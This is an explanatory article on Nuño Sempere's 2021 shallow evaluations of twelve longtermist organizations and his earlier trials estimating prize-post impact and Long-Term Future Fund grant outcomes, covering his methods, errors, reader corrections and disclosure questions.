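# Nuño Sempere's shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations

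## Why Sempere tried rough evaluations, and his two earlier trials

*Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* is a long post that Nuño Sempere published on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2021. It reviews twelve organizations that try to improve the long-run future. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. A shallow evaluation is a quick review, based mostly on public information, whose author states the uncertainties and does not claim to settle the matter. Sempere wanted to see how useful a quantified format would be for organizations of this kind, and he warned readers against using the results in real decisions as they stood. Michael Aird, who worked for two of the reviewed organizations, commented under the post that public evaluations of such charities were rare,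 apart from cursory or purely qualitative ones.

Sempere tried rough evaluations because of the kind of work longtermist charities do. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and longtermist donors pay for things like research on the safety of advanced AI or plans for feeding people after a nuclear war. GiveWell, the model for careful charity evaluation, focuses on global health. It estimates how much good a charity does per dollar and recommends the ones that do best. It can do this because people can count vaccinations and malaria deaths within a few years.

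Nobody can count averted extinctions. One participant in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a 2023 forum discussion, argued that even a project making visible progress may not be helping much, because progress on such complex problems is a poor proxy for success. There is also no common unit for comparing results. Sempere considered counting research papers, adjusted for quality, but papers in different fields lead to different outcomes. Another candidate was the "microtopia", one millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future. Much of what an evaluator would need to know is also private, and Aird thinks this is more often the case than with animal charities.

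Sempere at first hoped for estimates like GiveWell's, though far more uncertain. These could still be useful. Suppose one organization produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good for a given amount of resources, and another produces between 0.01 and 1,000. A donor would pick the first, even though both ranges are enormous and they overlap. Others thought even this too hopeful. In a 2024 forum thread, *Review of Past Grants*, a grant evaluator for a longtermist fund told donors not to expect rigor comparable to GiveWell's from anyone in the field: "Such analysis does not exist". The evaluator still expected longtermist donations to do far more good than donations to global health.

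Sempere worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit founded in 2019 to study forecasting and epistemics, meaning how people arrive at their beliefs. QURI does research and makes software, according to *Ozzie Gooen*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the researcher who suggested one of the trials below. The twelve reviews are part of *Estimating value*, a sequence of Sempere's forum posts that already included an experiment on small altruistic projects and another on a single researcher's output.

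Before Sempere, a forum user called Larks had also compared longtermist charities in public, writing an annual review for years of organizations working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Sempere mostly did not evaluate those organizations. When Eevee (2023), who opened the discussion about charity evaluators, asked why longtermism still had no GiveWell, Larks replied that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Anyone hoping to make such evaluation routine would have to reduce the work involved.

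### Ten prize-winning posts

In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (March 2021), Sempere made numerical estimates of the impact of the first ten posts to win the EA Forum Prize. The posts dated from 2017 and 2018 and had little in common. For example, one was a survey of the movement's members and another was a postmortem of a conference in Boston. Where a post described a separate project, Sempere generally estimated the impact of the project as well as the write-up, so the ten posts produced fifteen entries.

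Most of the estimates were in Quality Adjusted Research Papers, or QARPs, a unit that Sempere improvised for the purpose.

| Approximate value in QARPs | Kind of work | Sempere's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | A thoughtful comment | A comment on the details of setting up a charity |
| 0.001 | A good blog post | A post on influence over short and long timelines |
| 0.01 | An excellent blog post | *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* |
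| 0.1 | A fairly valuable paper | *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* |
| 1 | A particularly valuable paper | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* |
| 10 to 100 | A research agenda | The Global Priorities Institute's agenda |
| 100 to 1,000 or more | A foundational popular book | *Superintelligence* |
| 1,000 or more | A foundational research work | Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* |

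Sempere wanted the distances on this scale to reflect relative value, so that a good post would be worth about ten thoughtful comments, though he called that part a work in progress. Readers soon disputed some of the placements. One of them, jimrandomh, noted that a version of the paper on Goodhart's law had won a $5,000 prize for alignment research, which suggested that it belonged one step higher. The scale also ignored which cause a piece of work served, so a fairly valuable paper on animal welfare counted as much as a fairly valuable paper on AI.

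The simplest example of the method is the estimate for a failed hiring round. The Effective Altruism Foundation had made two job offers. One candidate declined, and the other was hired but did not work out in the first few months. Sempere guessed that the round had taken the equivalent of 1 to 10 people working full-time for two weeks, including applicants' time, or 0.5 to 5 months of work. He also guessed that one person produces 0.005 to 0.02 QARPs a month. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a loss of 0.0025 to 0.1 QARPs. Sempere ran his guesses through Guesstimate, a tool that draws random values from each range and so gives less weight to combinations of extremes. His final estimate was a loss of 0.005 to 0.07 QARPs, intended as an 80% confidence interval. The post's summary table lists the upper end as a small gain, apparently because a minus sign was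 left out.

Credit for successes is also hard to divide, because several parties usually have a claim to it. Projects are commonly credited with their counterfactual value, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, shows that this can count the same value twice. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, and a $2,000 project will produce 15 units of value if both of them pay. All 15 units would be lost if either dropped out, so each has a counterfactual value of 15, and the credits add up to 30. This double counting can also lead to bad choices. If Alice and Bob could each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units, but both wanted the most counterfactual credit, they would still choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20.

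The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the total among the contributors. One imagines them joining in every possible order, notes how much each adds on arrival, and takes the average. For two people, with V standing for the value that a group achieves:

Alice's share = ½ × [V(Alice) − V(nobody)] + ½ × [V(Alice and Bob) − V(Bob)]

In the example, Alice's credit is ½ × 0 + ½ × 15, or 7.5. Bob gets the same, so the credits now add up to 15. When every contributor is indispensable, the rule amounts to dividing the counterfactual value by the number of contributors. This doesn't hold for Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently, so that neither has any counterfactual value but each gets half the credit. The rule can mislead if Bob has already sent the money and cannot get it back. Alice is then choosing between adding 15 units and adding 10, and she would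 choose the worse option if she went by a Shapley credit of 7.5.

Sempere used the simple division for the prize winners, such as Larks's 2018 alignment review. Based on private information, he thought the review had moved between $100,000 and $1 million in donations. The organization Larks favored had produced about 12 papers or projects with $3 million, and Sempere valued each at 0.05 to 0.25 QARPs. He assumed that the organization's other work, such as training researchers, was worth 2 to 20 times as much as the papers. He subtracted up to half because some donors might have given to a similar organization anyway, then split the rest three ways between Larks, the donors and the charities. With mid-range values, $300,000 pays for 1.2 papers at 0.1 QARPs each, or 0.12 QARPs. Adding other work worth six times as much gives 0.84, a 30% discount leaves about 0.6, and Larks's third is about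 0.2. Sempere's own range was 0.04 to 0.8 QARPs.

Misha Yagudin, who read the post closely, thought this was odd compared with the entry on a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a randomly drawn winner decides where all the money goes. Sempere had valued the grants from a $100,000 lottery at 0.5 to 4 QARPs, five to ten times as much as a review that had moved at least as much money. He agreed that this was weird. Some of the gap came from the three-way split, and some from the high price of AI safety papers. The two entries also used different guesses about what a researcher produces in a month.

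Yagudin also objected to the way the model divided credit using Shapley values. Sempere's model gave the lottery winner 30 to 50% of the credit, although around 30 people had taken part in that year's lotteries and dividing credit by head count would have given the winner 3 to 10%. Yagudin did not favor a head count either, since it would make a very successful lottery with 100,000 one-dollar entrants worth less than an average comment. The Shapley formula is exact once someone has listed the necessary contributors, but choosing whom to list is a judgment call, as Sempere had said in the post, and here it could change the answer by a factor of ten.

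None of these figures could meet the usual test of a forecaster, who makes many predictions and then checks how many came true. No event will ever reveal what a blog post was worth. Sempere could only compare his intuitions with other people's, and within a day of publication readers had found three mistakes:

- Yagudin pointed out that the hiring round had taught the foundation something valuable, and had partly prompted its move to London.
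- A reader named Khorton had often seen people cite a critique of the climate charity Cool Earth, to which Sempere had given no more than 0.02 QARPs.
- Aird objected to the claim that the lottery winner's report could hardly have done harm. It had drawn attention to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), and people might otherwise have put their money and time to better use.

Sempere called the resulting error rate of about 30% "quite brutal" and said it was only a lower bound. The third mistake was arguably mild, since Aird still thought the report was unlikely to have done harm overall.

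The work had taken 10 to 30 hours. Sempere guessed that with practice each estimate would take 30 minutes to an hour, and Yagudin had recently rated about 150 project ideas, more superficially, in five hours. Sempere wanted the estimates only to be more accurate than the unspoken ones people would otherwise rely on. That standard is reasonable, but the trial could not show whether the estimates met it.

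### Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

In his second trial, published in June 2021 as *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere took on an easier question, which was whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and passes them on to longtermist projects. After a very short application process, it gave $95,500 to four grantees in *November 2018* (2018). In *April 2019* (2019) it gave $875,150 to 21 more, in amounts from $10,000 for one person's studies before a doctorate to $150,000 for an established organization. At least two years had passed since then, so the grants had had time to produce results. Sempere aimed to get 80% of the value in 20% of the time, so he based his judgments on brief searches for each grantee on Google, the effective altruism forum and the related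 forum LessWrong.

Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the project, had received $70,000 from the fund in the April round. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. He published only two of the individual reviews.

One of the two grants was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at roughly seven cents a view. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its real worth depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he could not tell. The other grant was $50,000 for a community hub in Moscow. The hub's website was in Russian, which Sempere did not read, and he relied largely on what the organizer told him.

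| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summed this up as "a 30 to 40% success rate", which understates the results. Grants that met or beat expectations make up 48% of the total by number and 41% by money, and 65% of the 17 grants with enough information to judge. The rate falls to the middle of Sempere's range, at 35% (6 of 17), only if one counts grants that exceeded expectations, not those that merely met them, and excludes grants with little information.

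The six grants with little information received more than a third of the money. At first Sempere took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The share of grants that succeeded would be 48% if all six had failed and 74% if all six had succeeded, and brief web searches could not narrow that range.

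Sempere and his readers disagreed about how to interpret the success rate. Sempere instinctively found it disappointing, though he allowed that it might suit a fund that backs many long shots for the sake of a few big wins. One commenter thought the rate was high enough to suggest that the fund might be taking too little risk. The commenter argued that if most of the value comes from rare, enormous wins, a fund that sticks to safe-looking applicants will succeed often but miss those wins. Sempere was not persuaded, because failures would count in a fund's favor only if the best opportunities were all-or-nothing bets, and he expected good projects to show at least partial results along the way. Another reader saw good calibration, since about as many grants had gone better than expected as had gone worse.

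The table cannot settle this argument, because its categories don't show the size of the impact. As one commenter observed, it is compatible with a single grant having done 99% of the good, and that grant could even be one of the disappointments. Sempere conceded that leaving out total value was among the things he liked least about the post. The prize-winner trial had tried to measure size but struggled to do it consistently, a problem the grants review avoided by not measuring size.

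It still filled a gap. In the 2024 thread *Review of Past Grants*, a participant reported finding that EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, had made hundreds of grants without ever publishing an assessment of the results. Someone else pointed to an evaluation of about two dozen grants from a few years before. The participant had not known about it.

By Sempere's own count, at least 3 of the 10 prize posts had significant errors, while the grants review had 2 significant mistakes and about six minor ones. He gave the number of grants as 24, though the table has 23. With either total, the rate of serious error fell from at least 30% to between 8% and 9%. This was probably in part because the second trial asked an easier question. But readers could also check all the reasoning in the first trial, whereas most readers of the second could check only two of the grant reviews.

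## How the twelve organizations were evaluated

Sempere evaluated whole organizations after estimating the value of individual posts and checking up on individual grants. The main text of the June 2021 post has nine reviews. An appendix has three more, which Sempere felt less sure about. These three are in the last three rows of this table.

| Organization | Main work | Sempere's tentative conclusion |
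|---|---|---|
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Research on feeding people after a catastrophe | Good case for the work, doubts about its execution |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | Promoting future generations' interests in the UK parliament | Very cheap and promising, no policy changes yet |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Research on threats to humanity's survival | A few strong researchers, too much unrelated work |
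| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | US think tank on technology and security | Competent, probably valuable |
| Future of Life Institute | Outreach, policy work and grants, especially on AI | Uncertain |
| LessWrong | Online forum | Produces more research than its staff could |
| Rethink Priorities | Research | Longtermist team too small to judge |
| Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance | New governance organization | Worth funding for two years, then reassessing |
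| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | Valuable, but unclear whether it should expand |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Research on preventing suffering on a vast scale | Unenthusiastic about the agenda, unsure of the impact |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Research institute at Oxford | Highly regarded, largely because of its status |
| Global Priorities Institute | Academic research on how to do the most good | Uncertain how the work leads to impact |

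Sempere left out most of the organizations in Larks's annual reviews. He also left out "meta-organizations", such as the Long-Term Future Fund and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, because they would have added complexity. He omitted the Centre for Long-Term Resilience because it had published too little, and the Qualia Research Institute because its plans seemed implausible. He felt least sure about omitting the Center for Election Science, which he did partly for lack of time and partly because its path to impact was "too solid". Most of the organizations he chose had "an impenetrable fog" in their paths to impact, which made them a hard test of the format.

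### Questions, answers and forecasts

Each review opens with an epistemic status, a short note on how confident Sempere is and what the claims rest on. For example, he was "very sure" that the parliamentary group was inexpensive but "confused" about the Center on Long-Term Risk. He then asks questions specific to that organization and gives tentative answers, usually followed by a conclusion and a list of sources.

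Some of the questions have answers that people could later check, such as how many full-time-equivalent staff Rethink Priorities would have doing high-quality longtermist research by 2025. Others, such as whether FHI was "figuring out important aspects of reality", would be hard to score.

Sempere also embedded 27 forecasts in nine of the reviews, using a script to load them from a document into Foretold.io, an open-source forecasting site. According to *Introducing Foretold.io*, users could enter a range such as "5 to 20". Sempere thought his questions were too ambiguous for Metaculus, a better-known site that also took time to approve questions. He only needed his own predictions, so the forecasts don't show what a group of forecasters would have thought.

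Forecasts can show whether an evaluator's confidence is justified only if someone later scores them. A search found no record of anyone resolving or scoring these 27 forecasts. Sempere's former institute announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that Foretold.io had not worked for some time and that the institute would wind the site down.

Sempere spent perhaps two weeks to a month of part-time work on the whole project, an average of less than two working days per organization. He hadn't recorded the hours for each review, and told a reader who asked that he should have.

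### Why there was no ranking

To rank the organizations, Sempere would have had to quantify every remaining uncertainty about each one and then convert the results into a common unit. He had no satisfactory unit, and quantifying the uncertainties was already difficult. For example, 80,000 Hours tracked the career changes it had caused and adjusted them for their likely impact. But in its annual review, it estimated that these changes captured only a minority of its value, and suggested that most of its past impact might have come from spreading ideas.

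An evaluator could try to work around this by measuring the value of the career changes and dividing it by their share of the organization's total impact. If the career changes are worth 100 units, the total is 250 units at a 40% share but 1,000 at a 10% share. Sempere had found that this kind of shortcut led to large errors in practice.

Even the number of staff was often unclear, because many organizations listed affiliates who worked part-time, were studying elsewhere or belonged to several organizations at once. Five of the nine people on the Future of Life Institute's core team mentioned other affiliations.

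Sempere wondered whether he should have asked the same questions about every organization, on topics like leadership, talent and operational capacity. Michael Aird thought tailored questions were reasonable, because organizations differ in how they hope to do good and in what could go wrong. He suggested that a few broad questions could apply to every organization, such as how important and neglected the problem is, with tailored questions under each.

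That compromise would have fixed some weaknesses in the reviews. Sempere considered three ways the parliamentary group could do harm: it might put politicians off longtermism by presenting the ideas badly, outgrow its leaders, or keep a better organization from forming. He judged that the benefits of an early start outweighed these risks. His questions about LessWrong and 80,000 Hours don't mention harm, so readers can't tell whether he thought the risk was small or hadn't considered it.

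A standard cost comparison would have helped too. The Center on Long-Term Risk expected to spend $1.83 million in 2021 and have 13.7 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Commenters on the draft found this surprisingly large next to 80,000 Hours, which had about $3 million and 19 FTEs. But the Center on Long-Term Risk was cheaper per person, at about $134,000 against $158,000.

### ALLFED's model of its own impact

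ALLFED looks for ways to produce food for several years if something like a nuclear war blocks the sun. Unlike most of the organizations, it already had a numerical model of its own impact. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* describes the model, which uses Guesstimate to compare money spent on such foods with money spent on AI safety. Some of the key values came from a survey of global catastrophe researchers. Aird found the survey's methods somewhat unclear, including how the researchers were chosen.

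Sempere put his own guesses into the model. The table shows each version's probability that money for these foods does more good than money for reducing AI risk.

| Version | Additional money now | At $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| ALLFED | About 95% | About 60% |
| Anders Sandberg, another researcher | About 100% | About 80% |
| Sempere | About 50% | 15% |

Sempere stood by his 50% estimate but thought the true figure at $100 million was probably higher than 15%. The gap between 95% and 50% made him distrust ALLFED's estimate. But he had arrived at 50% despite being a skeptic, so he concluded that the case for working on the problem was stronger than one might have thought.

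Much of the disagreement was about what preparation could achieve. In ALLFED's model, spending $30 million to $200 million would prevent 3 to 50% of the long-term damage from a nuclear war. Sempere had estimated only 0 to 5%, at a cost of $50 million to $50 billion. He worried about cost overruns, and the post's notes mention the Manhattan Project and the F-35 fighter jet.

He also noticed that his guesses about the risk of catastrophe depended on whether he asked himself about a year or a century. He suspected that he was reluctant to go below 1%, even for a single year. But a constant risk of 1% a year amounts to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century. He mostly used yearly figures derived from his estimates for a century.

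David Denkenberger replied for ALLFED two days after publication. He explained that the preparation budget did not have to pay for producing the food, because countries would convert existing factories, such as paper mills, after the catastrophe instead of spending billions beforehand. He cited a paper estimating that without such foods, people would spend about $90 trillion on stored food and about 10% would survive. It estimated that if the foods were available at $2.50 per dry kilogram, 97% would survive and spending would fall to about $20 trillion. ALLFED's model did not count that saving.

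Denkenberger also checked how Sempere was reading the percentages. Sempere had doubted that anyone could affect 3 to 50% of humanity's future. But the range referred only to the part of the future that a nuclear war would destroy, and the war might never happen. Denkenberger gave an example:

10% chance of war × 10% of humanity's potential lost × 50% of that loss prevented = 0.5 percentage points

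The result is a hundred times smaller than the 50% alone. Sempere replied that he thought he had been getting this wrong. He raised his upper limit from 5% to 15% in the model, but not in the post, and said his estimates changed slightly. The 50% and 15% in the post therefore come from inputs he abandoned within days.

The two still disagreed about how much preparation helps. Sempere doubted that someone with $100 million in 1980, knowing only that a pandemic or financial crisis was coming, could have made COVID-19 or the 2008 crash more than 10% better. He argued that plans fail or institutions forget them. Denkenberger answered that governments had already spent billions on pandemic preparedness, whereas ALLFED could find no preparations for feeding whole populations through a catastrophe lasting several years. He expected roughly logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending brings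 the same benefit, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. This is a good reason to expect more from the first dollars, but it doesn't show that they would prevent as much as 50% of the damage.

Sempere's doubts about ALLFED's competence had a weaker basis. He had heard from some colleagues and collaborators that its work was not high quality, and he called for an assessment by independent experts. The post still includes his complaint that ALLFED had not answered his questions about its budget and staff. Denkenberger could find no such inquiry, and Sempere conceded that he had probably confused allfed.org with ALLFED's actual domain, allfed.info.

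### LessWrong's votes as research time

For LessWrong, Sempere had to make up a measure of output. He assumed that 100 votes on posts represented about two weeks of a researcher's work. Users had cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, so:

40,000 ÷ 100 × 2 weeks = 800 weeks, or 200 months, or about 17 years of research

LessWrong had around six FTEs. Sempere concluded that it produced substantially more than one researcher's worth of work per staff member.

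This conclusion depends on his assumption that 100 votes represent two weeks of research, for which he gave no evidence. Counting four weeks to a month, as he did, six people work 288 weeks a year. Spread over 40,000 votes, that is 0.72 weeks per 100 votes, or about three and a half working days. If 100 votes represent less research than that, LessWrong produces less research than its staff could do themselves. Votes also depend on the size of the audience, so if twice as many people read and vote on the same posts, the estimate doubles even though nobody has done more research.

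The calculation also credits LessWrong with work that other organizations paid for. By Sempere's count, employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, wrote about a quarter of the most highly upvoted posts. He recognized that many posts might have appeared elsewhere without LessWrong. If nearly two-thirds of the research would have done so, the remainder would be worth about six years of work, and the advantage over the staff would disappear.

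Sempere described his graphs as a sanity check on his intuitions, and considered who was joining LessWrong as well as the vote count. The site was gaining about ten highly engaged users a year. He guessed that their intellectual output was comparable to that of a small or medium-sized research institute. Of 14 prominent users who had joined since the start of 2019, only about three belonged to organizations connected with effective altruism, which suggested that LessWrong was not just a place for existing researchers to post their work.

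A commenter called steve2152 cited his own move into AI safety as an example. In 2019 he had a full-time job, young children and no obviously relevant credentials. He started posting on LessWrong, got useful feedback, and was working full-time on AI safety by the time he commented. He said he had no idea how he would have got into the field otherwise. One case isn't enough to show how much of LessWrong's research would have happened anyway, but it is more direct evidence on that question than the votes are.

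### Sorting CSER's researchers

In his review of CSER, Sempere considers only how much of the center's work is highly valuable from a longtermist point of view. A colleague had told him that there was something "weird" about CSER. He skimmed the past research of the people on its website and put about 5 in an "aligned" group, about 4 in an uncertain one and about 14 in a group he called "unaligned or unproductive". By this count, between 22% and 39% of the researchers were doing work he valued, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are included.

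Sempere did not publish his criteria or the names in each group, so readers could not check his sorting. His last category also doesn't distinguish researchers he considered unproductive from those working on subjects he considered unimportant, a difference that would matter to a donor with other priorities. Sempere noted in the post that people who read a draft had called the assessment "almost unfairly subjective", and he invited readers to go through the staff page and apply their own values.

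Sempere declined to judge the longtermist work of Rethink Priorities, which had recently hired two longtermist researchers, one of them part-time, because he would have been evaluating individuals. CSER was larger, but he also evaluated it by judging individuals and then adding up those judgments. He was hesitant about the parliamentary group partly because it was close to CSER, so any mistake about CSER would affect both evaluations.

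Sempere gave his CSER review the epistemic status "Unmitigated inside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI timelines researcher, asked what this meant. Sempere explained that he had not averaged his view with that of CSER's leaders, though he probably should have, since they presumably thought their work was valuable and probably knew more about it than he did. Kokotajlo pointed out that this seemed to apply to nearly all the reviews. Sempere agreed, and said he had noticed it with CSER because his verdict was so negative.

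That answer is inconsistent, because if leaders' opinions of their own work are evidence, they should also affect the favorable reviews, and most of those would need the label too. Misha Yagudin, who had also commented on the prize-post estimates, gave a 75% chance that Sempere would accept another interpretation, that the review relied on Sempere's own debatable ideas about which research was valuable. Six weeks later, Sempere resolved that prediction as correct.

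### The Future of Humanity Institute's reputation

Sempere wrote that the FHI review "arguably shouldn't exist". The institute was too large for a quick evaluation. It had teams working on long-term strategy, AI safety, biosecurity and AI governance, as well as programs for training researchers. Sempere thought each probably needed its own evaluation. He had no recent annual review to start from, and the last quarterly report he found covered January to March 2020.

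Sempere started with a strong belief that FHI's staff were committed longtermists doing thoughtful work, and browsing their publications hardly changed his mind. So he used the institute's status as a "lagging indicator" of its quality. Status is some evidence of quality, since people usually earn it by doing good work, but it can outlast that work. Sempere himself asked whether FHI owed most of its status to a handful of very valuable projects, but he did not answer the question.

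Sempere relied on other people's judgment elsewhere too. He deferred heavily to 80,000 Hours's evaluation of itself. For CSET, he was influenced by Open Philanthropy's grants of $55 million in 2019 and $8 million in 2021. Without the continued funding, he would still have guessed that CSET's work was valuable, but he would not have been sure it was a comparatively good bet. Such deference may well be sensible for an evaluator with little time, but it makes the review less informative for donors who already know what Open Philanthropy funds.

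Sempere thought FHI's biosecurity team looked surprisingly small and suggested that failing to expand it might be a mistake. David Manheim, who worked with the team as a contractor, replied that it was larger than the website showed. He said it also worked with summer fellows, doctoral students and people at other organizations, and had recently taken on more people. Manheim agreed that FHI should publish an explicit account of how its work was supposed to do good and use it for evaluation. He wrote that FHI staff had discussed the idea, but it would take a lot of work and had not been a priority.

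Another of Sempere's unanswered questions was what the future of FHI's operations looked like. The institute closed in April 2024.

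## Publishing the evaluations: corrections, objections and imitators

Sempere published the twelve reviews instead of sending them privately to a few donors. This let people with better information correct him, but it also let everyone see his doubts about named organizations. Whether publishing was worth it depends partly on his goals, which Michael Aird asked about in the comments on the June 2021 post.

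Aird listed several possible purposes for the evaluations, from guiding small donations to making organizations work harder to look better next time. The post rarely discussed whether an organization could make good use of more money, so Aird suspected that donors weren't the main audience. Sempere answered that he mainly wanted to learn whether this kind of evaluation could be done, and to share what he learned. He also wanted to get to know the organizations better, improve his system for making many forecasts at once, and show what QURI could do. He said guiding small donors was "not an aim I had, but sure, why not", and answered "No, not really" to holding organizations to account.

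For larger grants, Sempere saw the post as a sample of research that a donor might pay for. He thought it plausible that spending $5,000 to $10,000 on a better version could improve a $50,000 donation by more than 10 to 20%, the share of the donation that the research would cost. For a $1 million grant, a $10,000 evaluation would break even by improving the grant by 1%. Ozzie Gooen was more interested in decisions on that scale.

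Gooen hoped that people outside QURI would eventually do most of the evaluations. They might become a standard kind of blog post, or one or two small organizations, independent of the large ones, might specialize in them. He later described the post as partly a test of whether negative information could be made public. Some organizations had poor reputations among well-connected people, generally because of poor work, but newcomers couldn't find this out. Another participant argued that silence was also bad for the organizations, because insiders could shun a group without telling it why. This reasoning is closer to accountability than anything in Sempere's own answer.

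### What readers added

Readers supplied facts that weren't on the organizations' websites. David Manheim, for example, corrected Sempere about the size of the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team. He called himself a "semi-insider" and said the information wasn't private, though it wasn't on the website.

Linch Zhang, one of the two longtermist researchers at Rethink Priorities, counted the team's working time, reasoning that readers with the data could evaluate costs more easily than research quality. By the end of 2021, employees would have put in about 1.9 years of full-time work. Four paid summer interns would add 0.75 years and a half-time volunteer about 0.33, for a total of roughly three. Using the total instead of employees' time alone would lower the team's output per year of work by more than a third. But the total isn't clearly the right figure to use, because the internships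 were meant more for training than for producing research.

Aird, who had spent three months as a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, disagreed with Sempere's impression that the center was fairly disconnected from other longtermist groups. He pointed to links such as former staff who had moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Legal Priorities Project and EA Funds. Another former fellow wrote that the fellowship had probably been their best career decision so far, and said 60 to 70% of the benefit came from the people they met.

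Gooen welcomed these accounts but warned that such comments probably lean positive, since people with bad experiences would worry about giving offense. Aird agreed. He pointed out that current employees might also hold back to avoid looking defensive, but he still expected the positive bias to be stronger.

The reviews support Gooen's suspicion. The complaints about ALLFED's competence and the remark that something was "weird" about CSER came to Sempere privately from colleagues. The people who publicly added information about an organization usually had some connection with it. Comments are therefore more likely to correct reviews that are too harsh than reviews that are too kind. Sempere didn't fully allow for this. He wrote that if nobody objected in the comments, he would assume the parliamentary group should expand, but people who disagreed had reasons to keep quiet.

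These corrections also took time that isn't included in Sempere's guess of two weeks to a month of part-time work. ALLFED's staff, for example, had to search for Sempere's missing inquiry. The reader who asked about Sempere's hours mentioned that Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities, usually reports the time spent so that readers can judge an evaluation's depth.

### Whom to name and whom to consult

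Eight days before the twelve reviews appeared, Sempere had published far less about the grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund. Sempere, in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?*, listed the options he had considered:

1. Publish every evaluation, including the negative ones.
2. Publish all but the most embarrassing, with a summary of the totals.
3. Publish only the positive ones, with the summary.
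4. Publish two, one about a fairly public figure and one about someone who had given permission, with the summary.
5. Publish only the summary.

He chose the fourth because it seemed the least risky. Most grantees had probably taken sensible gambles, and publicly judging them failures could make them feel worse or lead others to treat them badly. His judgments were also speculative, and a mistaken one could do the grantee a lot of harm. He showed the full set to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. But outsiders could not check any of his negative verdicts, because both published reviews were favorable.

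Sempere thought organizations and public figures were generally "fair game", which is why the twelve reviews could be much franker. Larks, the longtime reviewer of AI alignment charities, agreed about organizations that ask the public for money, but was less sure about those that get their money from a fund that asks the public. Aird added that a candid review of one person looks like an attack when it appears alone, but not when it appears among twenty others. Another respondent worried that grantees would stop applying if outsiders with incomplete information could publicly judge their failures.

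Several respondents discussed what to publish when an evaluator finds no public trace of a project. Aaron Gertler thought the responsible conclusion about an individual project was "it's unclear what happened". Sempere objected that silence is evidence of failure, because people write about their successes more often than their failures. Suppose half of all projects succeed, and that four in five successes leave a public trace but only one in five failures does. Of ten projects, five would leave no trace, and four of those five would be failures, so a silent project would have an 80% chance of having failed. Gertler accepted the reasoning but thought an evaluator should not publish such a conclusion about a named person, who might have fallen ill or taken a better job. He was more willing to draw conclusions about a whole round of grants. Gertler's approach seems better, because Sempere had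 followed up on some silent grantees and found real work.

Opinions also differed on whether organizations should see a review before publication. Sempere thought that two perspectives side by side might be more accurate, but that getting the second one "really adds a lot of overhead". He also remarked that organizations don't print their critics' views in their own promotional material. Larks recommended sharing drafts anyway, because organizations care about details that the evaluator considers irrelevant, and will use mistakes in them to discredit the whole review. He thought the evaluator had no duty to print the reply, and could fix the errors it correctly identified and leave the rest for the comments. Aird suggested that evaluators limit the work by giving a publication date in their first email and saying how much time they had for discussion.

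Gertler thought readers were right to trust an author less after finding small errors, since there were probably others they couldn't see. Sempere agreed, and said he might want readers to use his small mistakes to estimate how many larger ones he had made. If so, sharing drafts with organizations may make a review look more reliable than it is, because they will fix the small errors about themselves.

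ALLFED's case still favors asking first. A draft would probably have exposed the missing inquiry and Sempere's misunderstanding of the percentages before publication.

The forum's moderators later encouraged critics to contact the people they criticize in almost all cases, though they called this a practice, not a rule. One user objected that such expectations would protect influential organizations more than obscure ones. Another thought advance notice mattered most for small charities and for critiques that rest on many assumptions. Several of Sempere's reviews assess small charities and rest on many assumptions.

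### How independent was the evaluator?

Gooen wanted evaluators to be independent of large organizations, but Sempere had ties to some of the people he was judging. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists a $41,337 grant to Sempere for a year of independent research, with a payout date of November 29. He published his review of the fund's earlier grantees less than seven months later, on June 16, 2021. Oliver Habryka had helped lead the fund when it made the grants under review and was still one of its managers when it funded Sempere.

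Sempere mentions in the review that he skipped five grants because of perceived conflicts of interest, but not that the fund was paying him. A researcher who may apply for more money has a reason to be kind to the funder. There is little sign that Sempere was kind, since he found the grantees' results disappointing and several readers thought better of them than he did. The grant was also public. Even so, disclosing it in the post would have let readers judge for themselves.

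The same grant connected him to two of the twelve organizations. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, he would work partly with Gooen and partly with Phil Trammell of the Global Priorities Institute, continuing research he had begun as a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Sempere's review of the Global Priorities Institute doesn't mention this collaboration. It cites Trammell's research as a striking example of how philosophy might lead to practical projects, but its conclusion is lukewarm. Sempere also planned to evaluate QURI at the end of the year.

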